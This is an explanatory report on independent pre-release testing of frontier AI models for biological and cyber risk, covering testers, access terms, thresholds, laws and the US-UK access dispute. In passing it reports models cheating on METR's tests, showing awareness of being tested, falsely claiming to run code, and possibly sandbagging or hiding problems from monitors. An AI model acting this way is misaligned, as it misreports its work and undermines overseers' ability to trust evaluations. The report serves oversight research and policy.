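# Independent security testing of AI models before release: biological and cyber risks

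## What testing before release involves and which risks it covers

AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude can answer questions about virology and find flaws in software. Before releasing a new model, the company that trained it (the developer) tests whether it could give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether its protections would stop that person. The developer's own staff do internal testing, while government institutes, non-profit research groups, security firms and individual scientists from outside the company do external testing, also called third-party assessment. The developer usually publishes a summary of both in a system card, a report released with the model.

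Some of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Testers usually run them with some or all of the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Others are safeguard evaluations, which leave the safeguards on and measure how hard they are to get past. Readers need to know which kind of test produced a result, because a low score on a dangerous task suggests that the model lacks the ability only if refusals did not cause the score.

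Independent testing of AI models before release is a recent practice. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), traces its support for such testing back to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute that November (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and the United States announced its own the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The British body was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one became CAISI and then, in autumn 2026, CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, mentions an agreement with the Americans and the start of joint testing. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly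 tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release.

### What insiders and outsiders can each do

Companies still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and some of it could not realistically be done elsewhere. Staff can test successive checkpoints (saved versions) of a model during training and change the model if they dislike the results. They also have computing power that few outside groups could match. For GPT-5.6, a family of models from July 2026, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse) that work across many different requests, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

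Outside testers have no product to launch. Because they choose their own methods, they can catch a mistake that runs through all of the developer's tests. They can also keep their test questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI. In the article, Scale's head of policy argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, scoring well on familiar questions without the general ability those questions are meant to measure. A developer can also hold questions back from training, but the public then has to rely on the developer's word that it did so.

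The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, holds that outside assessments can complement internal processes but not replace them. That view is unsurprising from a developers' association, but the AI Security Institute, which does the outside testing, also saw limits to what such testing can show. It thought the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe, and described the result as a snapshot of the system's abilities and weaknesses.

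### The order of steps in a release

Testing begins while the model is still in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), use by employees, and release outside the company, with a safety review between stages.

Companies first test checkpoints internally, and the results can change their plans before any outside tester has reported. In August 2026, OpenAI ran a few days of internal tests on Astra, then unreleased, and concluded that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber ability on its scale (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since argued for an even earlier check. It proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that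 uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though it calls the full version of this an aspiration.

External tests often take place in the last weeks before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, gives the dates of one such test. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

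Work on the safeguards continued during the same period. SecureBio found that an early version, with the separate filtering programs switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Because testing and repair alternate, the model a tester sees in the first week may differ from the one the public gets, and anyone judging the results needs to know which version each one came from.

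After testing, the company decides whether to release the model and with what restrictions. For GPT-5.6, outside testers supplied evidence, but OpenAI made the decision. It wrote an internal report on the safeguards, fuller than the public one, which informed a recommendation by its Safety Advisory Group and then the company's decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly but reserved the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities for users it had vetted. It held GPT-6.1 Astra back.

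Testing should continue after release. The AI Security Institute suggests testing a model again when its developer makes a significant change, such as connecting it to new tools or allowing customers to train it further. It also suggests retesting when someone else discovers a better way to draw out abilities or defeat safeguards. Such a discovery can raise the risk even though the model itself has not changed.

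### The kinds of outside work

A developer that reports "external testing" may mean any of several rather different things.

In an independent capability evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own finding about what the model can do. The team may need a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. SecureBio calls such a version "railfree" and tested one for GPT-5.6.

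A safeguard evaluation relies on red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the system fail. Four private organisations red-teamed GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, while UK AISI ran several rounds and OpenAI made fixes in response. How much effort an attack took matters, as well as whether it worked.

Sometimes outsiders review the developer's methods instead of running the tests themselves. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The company worried that a malicious user might train the model to be more dangerous, so it tried to do this itself and measured the result. Few organizations other than the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so outside reviewers instead spent several weeks examining the methods and results. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure. The Frontier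 Model Forum acknowledges that this kind of review cannot catch errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test.

The remaining form of testing is structured probing by subject experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own end-to-end biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The specialists then scored the model's uplift, meaning how much better a person would do with the model than without it, for both an expert like themselves and a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards. Probing can pick up practical details that a fixed list of questions misses, but the novice score is still an expert's opinion. Measuring novice uplift directly requires observing novices as they work with and without the model.

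### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or hold the model back. Developers describe these thresholds in published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal form as an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, development or deployment pauses.

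OpenAI has two levels. In OpenAI's general definition, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a model with Critical capability could open pathways that did not exist before. The GPT-5.6 card gives the versions for each field:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
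| Cyber | Removes existing bottlenecks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Without human intervention, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or devises and executes new attack strategies from a general goal alone |

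Anthropic, the developer of Claude, divides chemical and biological risk in a similar way. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. CB-1 corresponds roughly to High and CB-2 to Critical, but each company picks its own tests and cut-offs. The Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

Turning test scores into a rating takes judgement. To test for High biological capability, OpenAI ran four question sets on GPT-5.6, each with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts perform. The threshold for a set of 350 virology questions was 31%, a rounded estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. At least one of the models passed the threshold on three of the four sets. OpenAI treated the whole family as High as a precaution, adding that laboratory studies might change that rating.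 None of the models passed any of the three thresholds for Critical capability. Two of those thresholds are informed guesses, based on a survey of 20 experts and the views of OpenAI's own specialists.

Risk thresholds are more settled than the consequences of crossing them. The newsletter ailabwatch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a High rating in biology or cyber triggers security controls and, for outside release, safeguards against misuse, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol as Critical in cyber and released both with what it called its strongest safeguards yet (quoted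 by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A Critical rating therefore does not prevent release, so much depends on the safeguards. The cyber part of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for Critical and some informational ones, but no longer has a heading for High.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The frameworks often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. An outside tester can therefore report a model's test score with confidence and still be unable to say whether the developer's own rule now applies.

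### The risks that the tests cover

OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement risks. Other categories get less regular treatment.

| Risk | What testers look for | Who usually tests it | How far outsiders can cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Laboratory knowledge, troubleshooting, biological design, uplift | Developers, specialist non-profits, government institutes, panels of scientists | Well for knowledge and planning; only through harmless stand-ins for actual weapon-making |
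| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws; long attacks on simulated networks | Developers, security firms, government institutes | Widely, since outsiders can build their own targets; real networks are larger and messier |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help with weapons beyond what is public | Government specialists with security clearances | Very little without clearance |
| Automated AI research | Debugging, training and improving AI models | Mainly developers, with some outside groups | Partly; the most realistic tasks sit inside the companies |
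| Loss of control | Deception, sabotage, evasion of monitoring, deliberate underperformance in tests (sandbagging) | Developers, specialist research groups, UK AISI | Partly; a model may behave differently when it recognises a test |

Outside testers can come closest to real conditions when they test for cyber risks. UK AISI spent five months building one simulated company network, or cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models could attack it without harming anyone. Even so, the institute stressed that its results showed the models' minimum abilities. Nobody can run an equivalent test in biology, because a full test would mean making a biological weapon.

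Testing a model for nuclear risks needs government experts because graders must know the correct answers about weapon design, which are state secrets. US law treats such information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, whether or not they work for the government. A developer without cleared staff therefore cannot write a serious test or lawfully keep the answers, and even the choice of questions could reveal which steps matter. Government specialists can hold the questions and answers, test the model in a secure setting and tell the developer only what it needs to know. Civilian virologists, by contrast, can write hard biology questions from their own work. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment is particularly helpful in classified fields, since developers may lack the data and expertise. When OpenAI updated its framework, it listed nuclear and radiological risk among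 the areas where it was still developing threat models and tests.

With automated AI research, by contrast, the difficulty is that the developers hold the best test material. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 used 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete alone, found so much cheating in its tests of the same model that it did not consider its main measurement robust. It based its judgement partly on results that OpenAI had shared. In tests for loss of control, UK AISI and the research group Apollo both reported that GPT-5.6 sometimes showed awareness of being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

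All of these categories cover risks that people had already thought of. Most of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The AI Security Institute does some open-ended probing, in which an expert starts from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far the model can get. It usually tries each scenario only once.

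## Who the independent testers are and what gives them access

Nearly all outside testers need the developer's permission, because few laws require a company to give outsiders access to an unreleased model. Even a tester that takes no money from developers needs a developer's goodwill to see the next model, so it matters who could have blocked a test as well as who paid for it.

### Government institutes

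Governments can bring classified knowledge to a test. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the minister responsible explained its purpose in a letter to a select committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. The institute's partners were to include the national security community and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's scientific arm, according to Parallel Parliament's record of proceedings, *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Staff with those connections can compare a model's answer with secret information about weapons or about how hostile states attack networks, while a civilian tester has to judge it from open literature and personal experience.

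The institutes have also had unusually deep access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes the cooperation that Anthropic reported in September 2025. Government researchers received models at several stages of development, in configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and data from the classifiers, the separate programs that filter requests and answers. Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI similarly credits the work of both institutes with concrete improvements to its systems. Both companies have an interest in showing that cooperation works, but they also concede that outsiders found things worth fixing.

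Government institutes need funding from politicians rather than fees from developers. The American institute, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That would put the British budget at around $80 million.

Those politicians have aims besides testing. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, £500 million of it directly in British AI firms (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Nothing suggests this money has influenced a test. Still, a government that courts AI companies may find a damaging test result awkward, and an institute inside that government has less freedom to publish one than a university has.

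### Non-profit research groups

The non-profits tend to specialise. SecureBio's staff can judge whether a model's advice on biology would work in a laboratory. METR focuses on long tasks, Apollo Research focuses on deception, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. In April 2025, Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which had claimed to run code even though it had no tool to do so.

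Apart from its expertise, a non-profit can mainly offer independence from the developer. METR is funded by donations and has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore has no paying client to lose when it publishes a finding that a developer might not welcome, such as its report of heavy cheating by GPT-5.6.

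Independent testers can lose access. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. It seems to have gone about a year after that without early access to another model, and no rule required any developer to grant it. Testers who want access to the next model therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

Donors may also have some influence on testers. A group whose funders worry about AI catastrophes might find it easier to raise money after an alarming result than after a reassuring one. Publishing the methods helps because other researchers can then check whether the data support an alarming conclusion.

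### Companies

Security firms employ people to break into computer systems, and they can build test targets that resemble their clients' systems. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, writes hacking challenges and tests AI models on them. OpenAI published the firm's results on GPT-5 in that model's system card. One of Irregular's test environments later proved faulty.

Irregular raised $80 million from investors in 2025, and AI developers are among its customers. This creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing, where the company being examined pays the examiner and decides whether to hire it again. Even an honest examiner may give the client the benefit of the doubt a little too often. Contract terms can reduce this pressure, and a group of evaluators has published minimum conditions for that purpose, known as AEF-1.

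Scale AI, which built a set of chemistry questions with CAISSI, has a different problem because Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49% of it in June 2025. Scale therefore has a conflict of interest whether it tests Meta's models or a competitor's. Its results could still be sound, but a reader would want to see the questions or have somebody else repeat the test.

One proposed remedy is to use assessors that cannot take developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which are private or university-run organisations that work under long-term government contracts. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they have no financial stake in whether a model passes, and several already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and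 cyber security. According to the paper, another layer of assessment would take more time and resources. The assessors would also depend on the government commissioning the tests, instead of on developers.

Developers are helping to write the criteria that private assessors may use. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical specifications that third parties can check. Shared criteria would make results easier to compare, but the criteria's credibility will depend partly on how much say the companies have over what counts as a pass.

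### Individual specialists

Developers also recruit individual virologists, chemists, security researchers and others for their practical experience, as OpenAI did to probe ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological risks.

Individuals have the weakest position of these testers. The developer usually selects them, may pay them, and decides how to summarise their findings. A specialist may spend only about ten hours with a model, whereas an organisation can spend thousands of hours building a set of tests. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent a scientist from publicly disagreeing with the published summary. A system card that reports "expert testing" should therefore state how many experts took part, how long they worked and how they were chosen.

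| Tester | Field | Funding | Work on unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards, loss of control | British government, roughly $80 million a year | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, jointly with the US; GPT-5.6; GPT-6 Astra |
| CAISSI | Risks to national security, including cyber and biology | US government, $10 million a year | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, jointly with the UK; public reports on hold since June 2026 |
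| SecureBio | Biology | Chiefly philanthropic grants | GPT-5.6; report on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| METR | Long tasks done alone, automated AI research | Donations, plus free model access and computing credits | GPT-4 and Claude 2; GPT-5.6 |
| Apollo Research | Deception, sabotage, awareness of being tested | Philanthropic grants when it began in 2023 | GPT-5.6 |
| Transluce | Tools for examining model behaviour | Donations | Report on a pre-release o3 |
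| Irregular | Offensive cyber security | Investors and customers | GPT-5, in OpenAI's system card |
| Scale AI | Question sets and red teaming | Customers and investors, including Meta | Its chemistry benchmark with CAISSI is a question set, not a report on one model |
| Individual specialists | Virology, chemistry, security and other fields | Often the developer | Probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, in OpenAI's own summaries |

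### The agreements and laws behind access

Most outside testing depends on an agreement that the developer could have declined. The table lists pre-release tests separately from periodic audits because a pre-release tester can still affect what the public gets, whereas an annual auditor may find that a company broke its own rules months earlier.

| Basis | Legal force | Outside testing before release | Periodic audit |
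|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with UK AISI and CAISSI | Voluntary | Allowed, not required | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 framework | Voluntary | Offered for cyber abilities, not required | No |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Not required | Companies agree to work with independent auditors |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign; a way of complying with the EU's AI Act | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | No |
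| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Not required | No |
| California SB 813, in its 2025 text | Bill | Not required | Only for developers that seek certification |
| California AB 1405, in its 2025 text | Bill | Not required | No; it regulates the auditors |

The European code comes closest to requiring outside testing. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for systemic risks, including biological weapons and cyber-attacks. A company may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but companies could end up using the second often, because few people can test for biological weapons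 and developers compete with testing organizations to hire them.

American states have mostly taken other approaches. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them choose their own testers. California's SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits, so developers who feared being sued would have had a reason to accept outside scrutiny. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules, but would not have required anyone to hire an auditor.

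#### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. The departments had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could show such models to the government.

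Under the framework, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which officials help to choose. Press reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, but the period comes before the release to partners, and companies now tend to give their strongest cyber models to selected organisations before releasing them more widely. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions an earlier draft of the framework that reportedly allowed 90 days.

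The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered model, even if a biological test showed that it gave dangerous help with a virus. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration had finished the framework by the deadline. An official confirmed this but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the text was still secret, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that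 his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer could train a model to do well on published questions and a list of the government's hardest cyber tests might help an attacker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable and argues that the government should publish the threshold but keep the tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government told companies which encryption key lengths or processor speeds brought a product under the rules, but kept its assessment methods secret. This is harder to do for AI models because nobody has found a measure of hacking ability as simple as key length, which is a single number anyone can look up.

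The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The federation also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish some.

It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the ban on 30 June, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treated the reversal as part of a volatile pattern. During those weeks the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump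 administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Later, CNBC's sources said that officials were deciding which organisations could use the companies' restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*; the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. De Mooy thinks the developers probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That is an inference about their motives, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its foreign customers overnight had good reason to take a request seriously.

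#### The White House Accord

The September 2026 accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. Companies that signed it agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, and to prevent their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports these terms from the copy Trump posted.

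An audit of that kind would address loss of control more directly than misuse. A model that gives a correct and detailed answer to a dangerous virology question may be behaving as intended, because its designers trained it to answer virology questions. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to the Associated Press. De Mooy notes that the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would add independent audits and security testing.

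### The dispute over American testers going first

UK AISI has no legal right to see an American company's model, but for most of its existence this hardly mattered. As late as June 2026, the government told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without testing by the institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received the model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release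 tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that the company had not publicly explained the decision.

A more general explanation came later that month, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber security office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed the request to Kelly, but a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). It is therefore fairly well established that the request was made, but less clear how far each company complied.

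A senior American official explained to Politico that the government wanted to test new models and secure American systems before any partner received them, and said this was already its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. There is a reasonable case for this, because if a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it adds another place it could leak from, and a short head start lets defenders fix the worst flaws. However, UK AISI had handled unreleased models for years and had tested some of them jointly with the Americans.

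The British and American governments can both examine a model before launch if the developer allows enough time. De Zoete wrote that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and Altman said OpenAI had submitted the same model to the American review. SecureBio needed nearly three weeks from first access to final report on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the American review takes its full 30 days and a British test about as long as SecureBio's follows, a developer would have to finish the model about seven weeks before launch. Companies that release a new model every month or two are unlikely to wait that long, so the second tester would probably get whatever time was left.

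Testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it. Researchers can still find weaknesses, but as eWeek observed, the institute misses the period when the developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, was in a similar position. Anthropic gave it Mythos 5 in September, after discussions with the European Commission, and OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra (Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with a newer version.

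British ministers played the dispute down. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models" and working with the American government, The Indian Express reported. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement left open whether the institute had regained access to the models in dispute. By November it had at least tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network. Narayan was cautious about how long any arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

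The absence of a British report may mean that the model's developer avoided scrutiny, or that a government told it to wait, so developers and outside readers should interpret it with caution.

### The state of CAISSI

If American testers are to go first, much depends on how well staffed and led they are. The NSA has the leading role in the cyber framework, but CAISSI is the body with experience of testing commercial models for several kinds of risk. The Associated Press examined CAISSI in November 2026 and found that it was small and had no permanent head.

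The centre lost two directors within a few months. The first lost the job within days of being hired in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also served as its acting director. Other staff have left too.

The centre had also stopped publishing. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told it to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, the centre was expected to keep evaluating models internally and sharing its findings with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do work that the centre was already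 doing. The text of the order partly supports their complaint, since it gives NIST's director only a consulting role in the cyber framework.

Partners still publish a little of the centre's work, as Scale AI did with the chemistry benchmark. A benchmark measures how models in general do on a set of questions, but it does not replace the centre's own account of what it found in a particular model and what it advised the developer to change.

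Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates federal policy on AI. The force's leader, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence.

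People who favour the closer tie think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has $10 million a year and no director, so it would benefit from a powerful sponsor. Its warnings might also have more effect if they went directly to the president's staff than if they appeared in a technical report that few officials read.

Critics fear that the White House could change or soften findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a broader shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which officials can decide in private and at their discretion. Risks to consumers and civil rights then get less attention. He thinks decisions with such large public consequences need a public explanation.

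The centre was already part of the Commerce Department when a White House official helped to silence it in June, so its formal distance from the White House gave it little protection. But the clearest known result of White House attention so far has been fewer published reports, which is not what supporters of a closer tie want.

Developers can also hire their own testers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Altman have both promoted independent evaluation firms, some of whose staff would work inside the laboratories. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that this leaves the government's role unclear. One reason for a government tester is that a company can restrict a private evaluator's access or stop using it, and may find that harder to do with a government. CAISI can also use classified information that private firms lack.

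OpenAI has asked the US government to give the centre more money and support. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre was still not publishing them in November.

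## Agreeing access, time, payment and publication

The terms that a developer and an outside tester agree on limit what the test can find. Two equally skilled teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one tested a version that refuses dangerous questions and the other tested a version that doesn't. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a tester has to negotiate: access to the model, information about it, and time. The two sides also need to agree on payment and publication, which affect how far readers can trust the result and whether they see it.

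How much a tester should ask for depends on the purpose of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists three uses for outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise. A tester confirming a claim mostly needs the developer's records, while one bringing an independent method mostly needs the model itself.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, a tester can send requests to the model and read its responses, but cannot look inside it. Charnock and colleagues define the category broadly, including helpful-only versions, successive checkpoints, the ability to switch off the filtering classifiers, and the raw chain of thought, which is the working that a model writes out before it answers.

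These kinds of access mostly keep testers from mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. A tester who has only the commercial product can test the model only with all its safeguards on, and rate limits may allow too few runs for reliable statistics. Turning off the classifiers removes one source of refusals, and using a helpful-only version removes the other, the model's training to refuse. If the model still fails, its chain of thought can help show whether it is unable to do the task or is deliberately underperforming.

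Black-box testers can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. With millions of users, it would give that answer often, but a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905).

Grey-box access gives the tester a partial view of the model's internals, which may include log-probabilities. These show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. For a short answer, the tester can then read off the chance of a dangerous reply instead of asking the same question thousands of times and counting the dangerous replies. This helps less with models that reason at length before answering, because the chance of each answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it, and the tester still has to sample different lines of reasoning.

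Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tester's own data. This reduces the risk of weak elicitation, where the tester's prompts fail to bring out an ability the model has. Fine-tuning access matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or that anyone can download, because an attacker could fine-tune them too. Testers who can also see the classifiers' responses can tell which failed attacks nearly worked.

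White-box access covers the whole model. Testers can read and change its activations (the internal values it computes as it works) and use gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. They can also train the model further and choose which behaviour the training rewards. These methods let them look for abilities that the model has but does not show, and for signs of sandbagging. The evidence that the methods work comes from models whose internals are public. It is reasonable to expect them to be useful on closed commercial models too, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside tester had tried them on one by January 2026.

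### Information and time

A tester may need information about the training data, the planned deployment, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Even a small disclosure can prevent an error. For example, if the developer uses the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) to make the model avoid a subject, a tester who cannot see that prompt may record the model's failure to answer as a lack of knowledge.

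For tests of agents, the harness (the software around the model) also matters, because a better one can raise the same model's score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots that answer one question at a time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

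OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model had misbehaved. METR found this reassuring because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring had caught them. METR was more worried about a future model that showed few such problems, because that model might have learned to hide them. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot determine whether a model is hiding problems, because the tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

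Internal test results help outsiders spot contradictions. With a full transcript, a tester can see whether the model failed because the task was hard or because the test was broken. A bare assurance is much weaker evidence. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which ruled out an open disagreement but gave METR no results to check.

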